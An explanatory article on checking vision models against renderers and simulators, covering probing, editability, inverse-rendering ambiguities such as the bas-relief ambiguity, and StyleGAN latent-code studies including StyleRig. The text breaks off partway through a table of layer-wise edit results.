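# Using renderers and simulators to check what vision models represent

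## What does it mean to check a vision model against a renderer?

A renderer is a computer program that turns a description of a scene into an image. The description consists of numbers, called scene parameters, that specify the shapes, their surfaces, the light and the camera, such as the angle of a head, the direction of a lamp or the distance between a ball and the lens. Whoever runs the renderer sets these parameters, and so knows exactly what each picture shows. A simulator also models how the scene changes over time. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) describes a simulator as something that holds a state, advances it by a rule and renders it into observations.

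Neural networks that process images come with no such list of numbers. Training adjusts millions or billions of weights until the network performs well, and nobody assigns a meaning to any of them. Researchers still say that a network "represents" the pose of a face or the depth of a room. They can test such claims with a renderer, because the true pose or depth in a rendered image is known. The strength of the evidence depends on how they set up the comparison and what they mean by "represents".

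### A disc and ten lines of code

A very small case is enough to introduce most of the ideas. A white disc of radius r faces a camera. Its centre lies x metres to the right of the line along which the camera points and y metres below it, and the disc stands d metres away. This program draws it on a black square of 64 by 64 pixels:

```
import numpy as np
def render(x, y, r, d, f=48, n=64):
    u, v = f * x / d, f * y / d     # where the centre lands
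    s = f * r / d                   # how large the disc looks
    img = np.zeros((n, n))          # a black image
    for row in range(n):
        for col in range(n):
            if (col - n/2 - u)**2 + (row - n/2 - v)**2 <= s**2:
                img[row, col] = 1.0 # white where the disc is
    return img
```

With x = 1, y = 0, r = 1 and d = 4, the result is a white circle with a radius of 12 pixels, centred 12 pixels to the right of the middle. Moving the disc away to 8 metres gives a circle of radius 6, centred 6 pixels from the middle. Halving the disc's radius at 4 metres also gives a circle of radius 6, but its centre stays 12 pixels from the middle. So you can tell from the picture whether the disc has moved away or shrunk.

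No method of fitting a renderer to an image can fully determine the scene. A disc with x = 0.5 and r = 0.5 at 4 metres produces the same image as the disc with x = 1 and r = 1 at 8 metres, because multiplying all four parameters by the same number never changes the picture.

### Codes, generators and recognition networks

A recognition network takes an image and returns a judgement about it, such as the name of an object or the distance of the disc. It passes the image through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations.

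An image generator turns a vector of numbers, called the latent code, into a picture. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator makes images from vectors of random noise, and the discriminator tries to tell those images from real ones (Borji, 2018, *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*). Diffusion models, which have since replaced GANs in most image generation, start with an image of pure noise and remove the noise over many steps. Their latent code is harder to identify because the starting noise and the activations at every step all affect the result.

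Neither type of generator contains a line like the one that computes `s` in the disc program. A GAN trained on pictures of discs might have a code of 512 numbers, which must somehow determine the circle's position and size. One direction in the code might move the disc away and change nothing else. Distance would then be a latent factor of the network, and people would call the code disentangled with respect to distance. Alternatively, every direction might mix distance with position and size. Borji listed disentangled latent spaces among the properties that a good measure of GANs should reward, but to check whether a particular code is disentangled with respect to distance, one needs to know the disc's distance in each picture.

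### Why interpretability needs a reference

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by its internal representations and computations. They often have no known correct answer to check their explanations against. For example, nobody knows what probabilities an ideal language model would give to the possible next words of a sentence, so a researcher who finds a component that makes one word more likely can say little more than that the change looks sensible.

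In a comment on Joseph and Nanda (2024), *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a reader argued that with images it is fairly easy to construct inputs that are more than toys and for which the best output is known. One example was the coordinate-based network, which stores a single scene in its weights. It takes a point in space as input, and its output describes what lies there. Someone can build a scene of any complexity in 3D modelling software, train the network on renders of it, and then look up the right output for any point in the 3D model. The commenter added that image generators were far smaller than language models of comparable ability, which leaves less to interpret.

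The commenter was replying to another reader, who had called studying several domains a reasonable bet but found it odd to call the move to vision crucial when mechanistic interpretability had not yet proved useful in any domain. That reader saw basic feasibility as the obstacle. This seems a fair objection to the post's enthusiasm, but it does not weaken the argument about ground truth, because doubts about feasibility are a reason to test the methods where wrong answers can be detected.

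This argument has a gap, because the 3D model supplies the correct output for each point, but interpretability is about what happens inside the network. A coordinate-based network can return the right colour everywhere without representing any object's radius as a separate quantity. The same commenter also suspected that image networks use many features that people have no names for. If so, a check against scene parameters will find only the factors that someone thought to put in the renderer.

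In an earlier forum post, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) proposed testing whether very different learning systems arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts as people do. A gear, in one of his examples, consists of an enormous number of atoms, but only its angle of rotation matters for predicting the gearbox. He planned, among other experiments, to train a predictor on a simulated environment whose abstractions are known, and then look inside the predictor for a learned model of them. He listed the need for an efficient way to check whether a system has learned a given abstraction as an unsolved problem. Joseph and Nanda's list of open problems includes a modest version of Wentworth's experiment, which is to run dSprites, a synthetic dataset of simple shapes with known position, size and rotation, through a vision transformer and see whether the internal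 representation is disentangled.

### Three ways to combine a renderer with a network

The most direct design is to feed rendered images to a network that has already been trained, usually on photographs. The experimenter renders the disc at 4, 5 and 6 metres, holding everything else constant, and compares the network's activations. This is rarely possible with photographs, because distance, lighting and background vary together in the world. However, the renders may look unlike anything in the training data, and then the activations may be weak evidence of how the network treats ordinary pictures.

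With an image generator, the experimenter has to work backwards from the picture to the scene parameters. The generator produces a picture of a disc from its latent code, without anyone choosing an x or a d. The experimenter searches for the parameters whose rendering is closest to the picture, a procedure known as analysis by synthesis, and compares them with the latent code. These parameters are estimates, so they are less certain than the ones an experimenter chooses when rendering an image. If the generator draws a slightly squashed disc, the search will still return a best x, y, r and d, even though the ten-line program has no parameter for squashing.

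In the remaining design, researchers train a network from scratch on the renderer's output and test whether it has recovered the renderer's parameters. Brodjian and colleagues built an environment for this, called Rayworld, that is similar to the disc program. Two discs move at constant velocity across a flat space, and an observer views them along a fan of 128 rays. Each ray returns the brightness of the nearest disc it hits, or zero if it hits neither, so a frame is a single row of 128 numbers. The only cues to distance are how many rays a disc covers, which falls as the disc recedes, and which disc hides the other. The full state is eight numbers, which give the position and velocity of each disc. A transformer with about 25 million parameters learns to predict the next frame from the earlier ones, without ever receiving those eight numbers.

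This arrangement gives the experimenter the true state at every moment and the correct response to any change in it. If someone moves a disc, the simulator draws the frame that should follow. But the arrangement does not guarantee that the network works the way the simulator does. Brodjian and colleagues point out that nothing in the task forces a predictor to represent the state. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that a model may exploit representations or computations other than those that generated its training data.

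### Three things "represents" can mean

Suppose a network is trained on pictures of discs that all have a radius of one metre. In its weakest sense, "this network represents distance" means that someone can read the distance from its activations. The usual test is a probe, a small model trained to predict a known property from the activations h of some layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the linear form as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where W and b are learned during training. The renderer supplies the true distances used to train the probe. If the probe then predicts distance accurately for new pictures, the activations contain distance information that a simple readout can extract.

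A probe's success is easy to over-interpret. In the disc example, the number of white pixels is roughly π(48/d)², so adding up the raw pixels gives 1/d² up to a constant. A linear probe for 1/d² would therefore succeed on the image itself, and its success on a later layer may mean only that the layer has kept information that was already in the image. By contrast, *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) cites work on pictures of real objects in which a linear decoder could read pose from the middle layers of a network trained only to categorise objects, but not from the network's input. A probe's failure is also ambiguous, since the property may be absent or the probe may be too simple to find it.

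A stronger reading is that changing the internal code changes the distance in the output. Suppose a generator trained on discs of many sizes draws a circle of radius 12, centred 12 pixels from the middle of the image. An experimenter adds a vector to its latent code and the circle shrinks to radius 6. If the centre has moved to 6 pixels from the middle, the new picture matches what the renderer draws for the same disc twice as far away. If the centre is still at 12, the edit has changed only the radius, whatever the experimenter called the vector. Brodjian and colleagues call this stronger property editability, and score each edit by how far it moves the network's prediction toward the simulator's result and by how accurate the whole prediction is. In their experiments every network passed the readout test, but success at editing varied widely. They note that when an edit along a probe's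 direction does nothing, the probe has not revealed a way to control the output, but another way of editing the network may still work.

The strongest reading is that the network computes distance and uses it to produce its output. Suppose a network receives two frames of a disc moving away, at 4 and then 5 metres, and predicts the next. The circle's radius shrinks by a fifth, from 12 to 9.6 pixels. A network that computed the distance, added another metre and drew the result would produce a radius of 8. A cruder network might just shrink the circle by a fifth again, which gives 7.68. Comparison with the renderer's output rules out the cruder method, but a correct radius of 8 doesn't show how the network computed it.

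To learn more, the experimenter has to intervene in the middle of the computation. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether changes to a network's internal states have the same effects as changes to the variables of a simpler causal model. Typically the experimenter runs the network on a second input, here a disc at 8 metres, then replaces the activations thought to hold the distance in the first run with those from the second. If they do hold the distance, and the rest of the network still adds one metre per frame, the next frame should show a disc at 9 metres, with a radius of 5.3 pixels.

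A specific prediction like this matters because an intervention can have an effect for reasons other than the one being tested. Hu and colleagues use an example from neuroscience to distinguish causal relevance from causal role. Suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches immediately disrupts their song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had disturbed downstream circuits, so the disruption did not show what the region itself does. Similarly, a vector that shrinks the circle might act on the outline in the last layer and have nothing to do with distance.

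Philosophers also require that a representation be able to misrepresent the property it stands for. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the word "representation" only for activations that meet this requirement, that carry information about the property, and that the model uses for its task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same criteria to networks that implement a causal model. Baker and colleagues are more permissive and treat information, usability and actual use as notions that suit different research projects.

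A renderer makes it possible to test for misrepresentation by experiment. Suppose a network trained on one-metre discs is shown a half-metre disc at 4 metres. The image is identical to that of a one-metre disc at 8 metres, so a probe that has learned to read distance will return 8. One could say that the network misrepresents the distance, or that its activations correctly represent the circle's apparent size. Distance and apparent size determined each other in the training images, so no probe or swap confined to those images can separate them. A training set with white half-metre discs and grey one-metre discs can, because a white circle of radius 6 is then a disc at 4 metres and a grey circle of the same radius is a disc at 8. Activations that represent distance have to differ between the two.

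## How is a renderer fitted to an image, and what can the fit not decide?

In analysis by synthesis, a program repeatedly guesses the scene parameters, renders them, compares the result with the image and adjusts the guess. Yuille and Kersten (2006), in *Vision as Bayesian inference*, proposed this as a strategy for both human and computer vision. In their scheme, quick cues such as edges suggest what might be in the picture, and a model that generates images checks each suggestion. In one of their examples, the cues suggested a face in the bark of a tree, and the program rejected the face because the face model explained those pixels badly.

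The method needs a model whose parameters cover what one wants to explain. For faces, Blanz and Vetter introduced one in 1999, the 3D morphable model. It is a statistical model of face shape and albedo, the share of incoming light that the skin reflects. It represents each face as the average face plus a weighted sum of typical deviations, so a list of weights describes the face's shape and albedo. A renderer can then draw that face in any pose and under any light.

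### The fitting loop

Take the smallest possible image, a single grey pixel of brightness 0.4. It shows a matte surface that squarely faces both the lamp and the camera, so its brightness is the albedo a times the strength of the light L. This program fits both numbers:

```
a, L = 0.6, 1.0              # first guess
for step in range(50):
    error = a * L - 0.4      # rendered minus observed
    a, L = a - 0.5 * error * L, L - 0.5 * error * a
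```

The last line performs gradient descent. It computes how fast the squared error changes with each parameter, then moves each parameter in the direction that reduces the error. The first guess renders as 0.6, which is too bright, so the program lowers the albedo to 0.5 and the light to 0.94, giving a product of 0.47. After more rounds, the albedo settles at 0.44 and the light at 0.91, and the rendered pixel matches. If you start from an albedo of 1.0 and a light of 0.6 instead, they settle at 0.91 and 0.44, and the pixel matches just as well.

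The loop is the same with a real renderer, but the gradient is harder to obtain. The disc program from the previous section makes every pixel either 0 or 1. Moving the disc by a thousandth of a pixel usually changes nothing and occasionally flips a pixel, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show which way to move the disc. A differentiable renderer avoids this, for example by giving each pixel on the disc's edge a brightness equal to the fraction of the pixel that the disc covers. In *Eclipse*, Verbin, Mildenhall and colleagues (2023) use a differentiable ray tracer, which simulates the paths of light and also returns the gradients. They note that recent work on such ray tracers has concentrated on the edges of objects and shadows, where brightness jumps.

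A gradient only indicates which small changes would reduce the error. If the guessed disc does not overlap the disc in the picture, sliding it a little to either side leaves the error unchanged. Shrinking it does lower the error, so the fit may make the disc vanish instead of finding its place. A good first guess therefore matters a lot, and researchers began to train networks to supply it. In 2015 Kulkarni and colleagues trained a network to turn an image into a code with separate entries for properties such as pose and light, while a second network, rather than a real renderer, turned the code back into an image. MoFA, a system for faces that Tewari and colleagues presented in 2017, used a fixed renderer with a morphable model in place of the second network. The pixel error passed back through the renderer into the network during training, and afterwards the network could estimate pose,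 shape, expression, skin reflectance and lighting in a single pass. This is much faster than a separate search for each image, but the image still does not determine which of two sets of parameters is correct if they render identically, because they also give the same training error.

### The objective and its Bayesian reading

Most fits of this kind minimise a sum of two terms. Write θ for the list of scene parameters, I for the image, R(θ) for the rendering and p for a pixel:

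```
E(θ) = Σ_p (I_p − R_p(θ))² / 2σ²  +  Σ_k θ_k² / 2s_k²
```

The first term is the pixel error, and the second is a penalty for implausible parameters. In a morphable model, each θ_k measures how far a face departs from the average in one direction, and s_k is the typical size of that departure among the scanned people. A nose at three times the typical distance from the average gets nine times the penalty of a nose at the typical distance.

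Bayes' rule gives a reason to add these two terms. The probability of a scene given an image is proportional to the probability of the image given the scene, times the probability of the scene before seeing the image: p(θ|I) ∝ p(I|θ) p(θ). If the pixel noise is Gaussian with width σ, and each parameter follows a Gaussian with width s_k, then E is the negative logarithm of this product, up to a constant. The θ with the smallest E is then the most probable scene.

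Yuille and Kersten illustrate the role of the prior probability p(θ) with letters. Some marks on a page could be a B behind a bar, or a few letter fragments that happen to line up. The B is more likely if the bar is black and visible, but chance alignment is more likely if the bar would have to be white on a white page. In both cases the two descriptions produce the same marks, so only the prior can make one more likely than the other.

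If a fit reports only the minimum of E, readers can't tell whether other solutions fit equally well or almost as well. For the grey pixel with no penalty term, every pair of numbers with a product of 0.4 fits equally well, and the program returned whichever pair was near its starting point.

### Different scenes with the same image

If the surface in that pixel has an albedo of 0.8 and is lit at strength 0.5, a surface with an albedo of 0.4 lit at strength 1.0 would give the same pixel. More pixels do not help if a single lamp of unknown strength lights them all, because doubling the light and halving every albedo leaves the image unchanged.

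The disc's size and distance trade off in the same way, because a disc of radius 1 metre at 5 metres and one of radius 2 metres at 10 metres both span an angle of about 22.6 degrees.

Richer scenes offer more ways to make the trade. Karsch (2015), in *Inverse Rendering Techniques for Physically Grounded Image Editing*, reproduces an illustration by Adelson and Pentland of what looks like a folded sheet of several colours. The same image could come from a flat painting, an oddly shaped sculpture of one colour, or a plain surface under an elaborate arrangement of lamps. Verbin and colleagues note that a matte ball in a room with small, sharp lights can look exactly like a mirror-like ball in a room where the light is already blurred, because a matte surface spreads light out and so blurs its surroundings.

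The inverse problem of recovering a scene from an image is ill-posed when two scenes give exactly the same image, and a cleaner image of the same kind would not help. A milder problem arises when the scenes give slightly different images. The inverse problem is then ill-conditioned, which means that a little noise can change the answer greatly. For example, a matte ball blurs fine detail in the lighting so heavily that, even if the ball's material is known, a tiny error in the pixels can completely change the estimate of that detail.

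### The bas-relief ambiguity

A bas-relief is a shallow carving that looks fully rounded from the front. In *The Bas-Relief Ambiguity*, Belhumeur, Kriegman and Yuille (1999) proved that every matte object has a family of flattened, stretched or slanted versions that look the same as it does. Their proof assumes distant lamps and parallel lines of sight, which a distant camera roughly has.

Let f(x, y) be how far the surface stands out toward the viewer at each image point, with slopes f_x and f_y. Let (s₁, s₂, s₃) be an arrow toward the lamp, whose length is the strength of the light and whose third component points toward the viewer. For any λ above zero and any μ and ν, the twin is:

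```
relief:  f  →  λf + μx + νy
light:   (s₁, s₂, s₃)  →  (s₁, s₂, λs₃ + μs₁ + νs₂)
albedo:  a  →  (a/λ) · √((λf_x + μ)² + (λf_y + ν)² + 1) / √(f_x² + f_y² + 1)
```

The number λ flattens or stretches the relief, while μ and ν add a slant. A ridge on flat ground shows how changes in shape, lighting and albedo can cancel. Both sides of the ridge slope at 45 degrees, the albedo is 0.5 everywhere, and the lamp is at (0.4, 0, 0.8). The side facing the lamp has a brightness of 0.42, the other side 0.14, and the ground 0.40. Suppose the ridge is then halved in height, so that λ = 0.5 and μ = ν = 0. The lamp moves to (0.4, 0, 0.4), which is weaker and closer to the ground, and the albedo rises to 0.79 on the slopes and 1.0 on the ground. The brightnesses are still 0.42, 0.14 and 0.40.

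Shadows don't help measure height, because the transformation changes the light along with the surface and leaves the shadows the same. A step 2 centimetres high, in light that drops 1 centimetre for every 2 it travels sideways, casts a shadow 4 centimetres long. If the transformation halves the step, it also makes the light drop 1 centimetre for every 4, so the shadow is still 4 centimetres long. This works for any shape, because the transformation keeps straight lines straight, so a ray that grazed one point and landed on another still does. Places that are dark because they face away from the lamp also remain facing away from it.

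Leonardo da Vinci criticised low relief because its shadows would be shallower than those of a fully three-dimensional figure. Belhumeur and colleagues reply that he overlooked that moving the lamp can make the shadows match. They agree with him about complex reliefs where figures cast shadows on each other and on the background. Kriegman and Belhumeur extended the result for shadows to perspective views and nearby lamps, where shapes with the same shadows form a four-parameter family.

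The same transformation of shape and albedo works for every lamp, so a hundred photographs from the same viewpoint, each under a different unknown lamp, would determine λ, μ and ν no better than a few would. A small movement doesn't determine λ either. In the conference version of the paper, Belhumeur and colleagues rendered a laser-scanned head turned by 5 degrees and found that it looked nearly identical to a flattened head turned by 7 degrees and a stretched one turned by 3.5 degrees.

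The exact result requires a change of albedo that few real objects would happen to have. But in the 1999 paper, frontal images of the head gave few clues to its true shape even when its albedo was left unchanged and λ ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. Only much stronger flattening, such as tenfold, was apparent from the shading.

### Identity and expression in face models

The ambiguities so far arise because a flat image loses information about a solid scene. Egger, Sutherland and colleagues (2021), in *Identity-Expression Ambiguity in 3D Morphable Face Models*, describe one that remains even when the 3D shape is fully known. Later versions of the morphable model describe a face as

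```
face = average + A·i + B·e
```

where the columns of A are deformations that distinguish people, the columns of B are deformations caused by expressions, and i and e are the weights. If no column is a combination of the others, each face the model can produce has exactly one i and one e. However, real faces never match the model perfectly. If some identity deformation points in nearly the same direction as an expression deformation, a small error in the shape can move a large amount of weight from one to the other.

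Egger and colleagues proved that the volume of weights compatible with a given amount of noise grows in proportion to 1/sin θ for each angle θ between the two sets of deformations. This factor is 1 at 90 degrees, about 6 at 10 degrees, and about 57 at 1 degree. They measured the angles in two widely used models built from 3D scans, the Basel Face Model and FLAME, and in a third learned from images and videos. In all three, even the leading deformations were not at right angles, and the smallest angle fell quickly as they included more deformations.

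They then generated random faces with both an identity and an expression, and tried to reproduce each one with identity weights alone or with expression weights alone. Both came close, although the full model did better, and expressions were easier to reproduce with identity weights than identities were with expression weights. With photographs, the Basel model produced very similar images whether it used identity alone, expression alone or both. For some photographs the weights were about equally plausible in each case, so the penalty term could not be used to determine which answer was right.

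The paper acknowledges that this test was deliberately extreme. A normal fit uses both sets of weights and picks the most probable mixture, which has worked well enough to recognise people across expressions. But if someone fits a face model to a generator's pictures and finds that one direction in the latent code changes "expression", the evidence is weakened because some of that change may be identity that the fit assigned to the expression weights.

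### What breaks a tie

Breaking a tie between scenes takes new information that distinguishes them. For size and distance, this can be a second view. If the camera moves 1 metre sideways, the disc at 5 metres shifts by 9.6 pixels in the image and the larger disc at 10 metres shifts by 4.8. The experimenter has to know how far the camera moved, because the larger disc would also shift by 9.6 pixels if the camera moved 2 metres.

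Soatto (2008), in *Steps Toward a Theory of Visual Information*, argues that perception depends on control over the sensor, because an observer who can move can look behind an obstacle or come closer. A researcher working with a generated image can't do this unless the generator can draw the same scene from another position.

Known lights resolve the bas-relief ambiguity. Three photographs under three known lights, from directions that do not lie in one plane, give three equations at each lit pixel. There are also three unknowns, because albedo and surface direction together form a single three-dimensional vector. If the lights are unknown but all have the same strength, or if the albedo is constant or known, Belhumeur and colleagues show that the only remaining ambiguity is between the true surface and its inside-out version, which shadows can resolve. In the ridge example, constant albedo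 rules out the flattened version because its ground is lighter than its slopes.

Highlights help because the bas-relief family exists only for matte surfaces. A highlight's position depends on the surface's actual slope, which the bas-relief transformation changes. *Self-calibrating Photometric Stereo by Neural Inverse Rendering* (Li and Li, 2022) uses this to recover shape, light directions and light strengths together, fitting the highlights gradually from shiny to rough.

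Verbin and colleagues use the fact that someone walking around an object blocks a different part of the surrounding light in each photograph. The blocked light appears as a sharp dark patch on a mirror-like ball but as a faint, soft shadow on a matte one, so the two explanations of the ball no longer give the same image. Their method fits the materials, the lighting and the shapes of the unseen obstacles by gradient descent. Fitting the obstacles adds unknowns but makes the problem better conditioned, because their sharp edges carry the fine detail that a matte surface would otherwise blur away.

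### Learned priors

When no such evidence is available, the prior determines the answer. In the one-pixel example, a penalty for albedos far from 0.5 would make the program settle on an albedo of 0.5 and a light of 0.8, whatever its starting point. This answer is plausible and matches the pixel perfectly, but it is wrong if the surface's albedo was 0.8.

In *Unveiling the Ambiguity in Neural Inverse Rendering* (2024), Kouros, Wu and colleagues show how large such errors can be in a modern system without strong priors. They rendered a car and a helmet under three lightings and fitted a separate model to each set of images. The recovered materials should have matched because the objects were the same. Instead, the albedo and the reflectance for light arriving head-on differed between lightings, and some of the objects' colour ended up in the estimated surroundings. Roughness and surface direction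 were more consistent.

In a second experiment, one property of a finished fit was set to a wrong value and frozen while one other property was allowed to adjust. The adjustment easily compensated for a wrong albedo or head-on reflectance, but compensated poorly for wrong roughness, geometry or surroundings. If other parameters can hide an error in a property, a good match to the image is poor evidence that the property is correct.

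Recent methods take their priors from diffusion models trained on synthetic objects with known materials. *IntrinsicAnything* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024) addresses two common mistakes. Fits tend to make a white object yellow when the light is yellow, and to treat a hard shadow as part of the surface colour. The paper's diffusion models generate an albedo image and a highlight image from each photograph, and the objective penalises departures from both. The paper reports more accurate materials than earlier methods on several benchmarks. But the generated albedos vary in overall brightness from view to view, so the objective compares them with the fitted albedo only after matching brightness and contrast. The albedo term can therefore discourage shadows in the fitted albedo, but it can't distinguish an albedo of 0.8 under dim light from one of 0.4 under bright light.

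Kouros, Wu and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Spec-Gloss Surfels and Normal-Diffuse Priors for Relightable Glossy Objects*, add learned estimates of surface direction and matte colour to the fit, and report more realistic results when they relight the fitted objects. They use the colour estimate only early in the fit, since the fit may end up more accurate than the estimate. They also use separate numbers for a material's base colour and the colour of its reflections. A common description of materials derives the colour of a metal's reflections from its base colour, so an error in one forces an error in the other. They claim only to reduce the ambiguity, which they call a long-standing open problem.

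Learned priors have a further drawback when a renderer is used to check a neural network. The prior is itself a neural network, so where the image doesn't determine the albedo, the measured value depends partly on what that network learned in training. If the measurement agrees with a generator's latent code, the reason could be that both networks learned the same biases from similar pictures. These problems remain even if the renderer perfectly models how the image was formed, and a wrong renderer adds errors of its own.

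It is often safer to compare a code with quantities that the image determines. These are the ratios x/d, y/d and r/d for the disc, and the product of albedo and light for the grey pixel. Suppose a generator's code contained r/d exactly, but a researcher compared it with fitted values of d that depended mostly on where each search began. The code would look disordered, although the disorder came from the fits.

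## Can a 3D face model explain StyleGAN's latent codes?

StyleGAN is a GAN that generates portraits of people who do not exist, and many of the portraits are hard to tell from photographs. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, designed it so that the latent code acts on the picture at several scales. Some parts of the code turned out to affect head pose and others the colours. A 3D morphable face model can describe a generated face's pose, expression and lighting in numbers, so researchers can use it to test how far the code separates these properties.

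### A code with eighteen layers

StyleGAN first converts a random vector z of 512 numbers into another vector w of the same length, using a small eight-layer network. The generator starts from a learned block of numbers that is the same for every face. It passes this block through 18 layers, two for each resolution from 4 by 4 pixels up to 1,024 by 1,024. The vector w enters at every layer, whereas in earlier GANs the latent code entered only at the first.

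At each layer, w sets two numbers, a scale and an offset, for each feature map (a grid of activations that responds to one kind of pattern). The layer adjusts the map to an average of zero and a variance of one, then multiplies it by the scale and adds the offset. This adjustment erases the strength that earlier layers gave the map, so each layer's scale and offset directly control only the next step of the computation.

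Normally all 18 layers receive the same w, but an experimenter can give each layer its own vector, which makes a code of 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers. Karras and colleagues did this by copying part of one face's code into another's. The layers at 4 and 8 pixels carried over the pose, face shape, general hairstyle and any glasses. Those at 16 and 32 pixels carried over smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open, and the remaining layers mainly colours and fine texture. The layers therefore separate coarse features from fine ones, but they don't separate individual scene parameters such as pose and face shape, which are copied together.

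Converting z to w can help separate factors such as sex and hair length. Suppose the training photographs include men and women with short hair, but only women with long hair. Every z that the generator is likely to receive has to produce a plausible picture, so the mapping from z to image features has to curve to exclude long-haired men. The vectors w need not follow any fixed distribution, so the eight-layer network that computes them from z can undo much of this curvature. Karras and colleagues argue that training favours this because realistic pictures should be easier to generate from a code whose factors are separate.

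### Directions found without a renderer

Most work on StyleGAN's latent code w involves searching for a direction n such that changing the code to w + αn changes one property of the image. Researchers first found such directions without using any face model.

In *InterFaceGAN*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) used labels to find the direction n for each attribute. They generated 500,000 faces and used a separate network to score each one for smile, age, gender, eyeglasses and whether the head turned left or right. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and used most of them to fit a flat boundary between the two groups of codes. The direction n is perpendicular to this boundary. In PGGAN, StyleGAN's predecessor, the boundaries correctly classified over 95% of the held-out extreme faces and over 75% of the other 480,000 faces.

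Moving a code along one attribute's direction could also change other attributes. Moving a PGGAN code along the eyeglasses direction raised the score for eyeglasses by 0.24 and the score for being male by 0.37. In the training photographs, older men wore glasses more often than other people, and the generated faces reproduced this correlation. Shen and colleagues could reduce the mixing by subtracting from one direction the part that lies along another. If the age direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the gender direction is (1, 0), the subtraction leaves (0, 0.8), which is perpendicular to the gender direction. In StyleGAN's w, almost all the directions were already perpendicular, but ageing a face still tended to add glasses, so perpendicular directions do not guarantee separate effects in the picture.

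*GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) finds directions without labels by sampling many vectors w and applying principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. A person then moves some faces along each direction and names what changes. In StyleGAN2, a later version of StyleGAN, the first component mostly changed gender, and the second changed both gender and head rotation. Applying the second component to only the first three layers rotated the head with less change in gender.

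SeFa doesn't even need samples. Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, start from the first operation that the generator performs on its code, y = Az + b, where A and b are trained weights. Moving the code by αn changes y by αAn, whatever the starting code, and if An is zero the picture stays the same. They therefore look for the directions that change y most:

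```
maximise ‖A n‖²  subject to  ‖n‖ = 1
solutions: the eigenvectors of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalues
```

For StyleGAN, A is the matrix that turns the code into scales and offsets, and the matrices of several layers can be stacked. The calculation takes less than a second. *OptGAN* (2022) describes SeFa as roughly PCA applied to the weights, whereas GANSpace applies PCA to the codes.

SeFa's directions mixed factors more than InterFaceGAN's. In Shen and Zhou's comparison on PGGAN, SeFa's rows for gender and eyeglasses are identical because the same direction had to be used for both. That direction raised the score for being male by 0.55, for age by 0.46 and for eyeglasses by only 0.09. They explain that glasses change the picture too little to rank highly under SeFa's criterion.

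Variance and weight size have little to do with what is in the scene. Suppose w encoded head rotation and gender along two perpendicular directions, and varied equally and independently along both. Every other pair of perpendicular directions in that plane would have the same variance, so PCA could return two equal mixtures of rotation and gender. If the two properties were correlated in the photographs, PCA would return a mixture. Labels help, but they contain the same correlations and don't provide units. A step along InterFaceGAN's pose direction turns the head further to one side, but the method doesn't determine by how many degrees.

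### How StyleRig connects a face model to the code

In *StyleRig*, Tewari, Elgharib and colleagues (2020) took the units from a morphable model that describes a face with 257 numbers: 80 for shape, 80 for skin reflectance, 64 for expression, 27 for lighting, 3 for rotation and 3 for position. They left StyleGAN's weights unchanged and sampled 200,000 codes and their images. Each code could combine up to five different vectors w across its 18 layers, so that networks trained on the codes could learn what each layer does separately.

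The first of these networks, F, computes the 257 parameters from a code. Nobody knows the correct parameters for a generated face, so Tewari and colleagues trained F as in the earlier system MoFA, by rendering a face from F's parameters and comparing it with StyleGAN's picture. They also compared the positions of 66 landmarks on the two faces. Unlike MoFA's network, F received only the code, not the picture.

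StyleGAN's latent code determines the picture, so anything visible in the picture can in principle be computed from the code. F's renderings resembled the pictures even though F has only three layers, so pose, expression and lighting must be fairly easy to compute from the code. This does not show whether StyleGAN uses those quantities to draw the face.

The second network, RigNet, takes a code and some target parameters, such as a head rotation, and returns an edited code. Its training has no correct answers either, because StyleGAN offers no second picture of the same person in the new pose. Tewari and colleagues used pairs of generated faces instead. Suppose face W looks straight ahead with a neutral expression, and face V is laughing with its head turned by 30 degrees. RigNet receives W's code and V's rotation. F then reads the parameters of the edited code, and three losses judge the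 result:

- The editing loss checks the rotation. If F reads 20 degrees from the edited code, the renderer draws V's face with its rotation changed from 30 to 20 degrees. The nose and mouth no longer line up with V's picture, and this mismatch is the error.
- The consistency loss checks everything else. The renderer draws W's face with its own rotation but with the expression, lighting and identity read from the edited code. If the edited face has started to laugh, its mouth will not match W's picture.
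- The reconstruction loss requires RigNet to return W's code unchanged when the target parameters are the ones that F already reads from W.

Tewari and colleagues compared images because penalizing errors in the parameters directly did not work well. The same numerical error can be obvious in the image for one parameter and invisible for another.

StyleRig also tested training without some of the losses. Without the reconstruction loss, the edited codes could drift away from the ones StyleGAN normally uses, and the pictures stopped being faces. Without the consistency loss, changing the lighting also changed other properties, such as the pose. StyleRig did not test removing the editing loss, since RigNet would then not have been trained to edit anything.

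### Where rotation, expression and light sit

Trained with all three losses, RigNet could smoothly change the pose, expression and lighting of generated faces. Tewari and colleagues measured how far each of the 18 vectors moved, averaged over 2,500 edits, to find out which parts of the code RigNet used. Changing the rotation mostly moved the coarse vectors, and changing the expression moved both coarse and medium ones. Light direction depended mainly on the medium vectors, while the fine vectors mattered for the light's overall colour.

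How far a vector moves is indirect evidence, because some of the movement may do nothing to the picture. InterFaceGAN provides a more direct check. Shen and colleagues applied their directions to a few layers at a time and measured how much the attribute scores changed:

| Layers changed | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
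| 0–1 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
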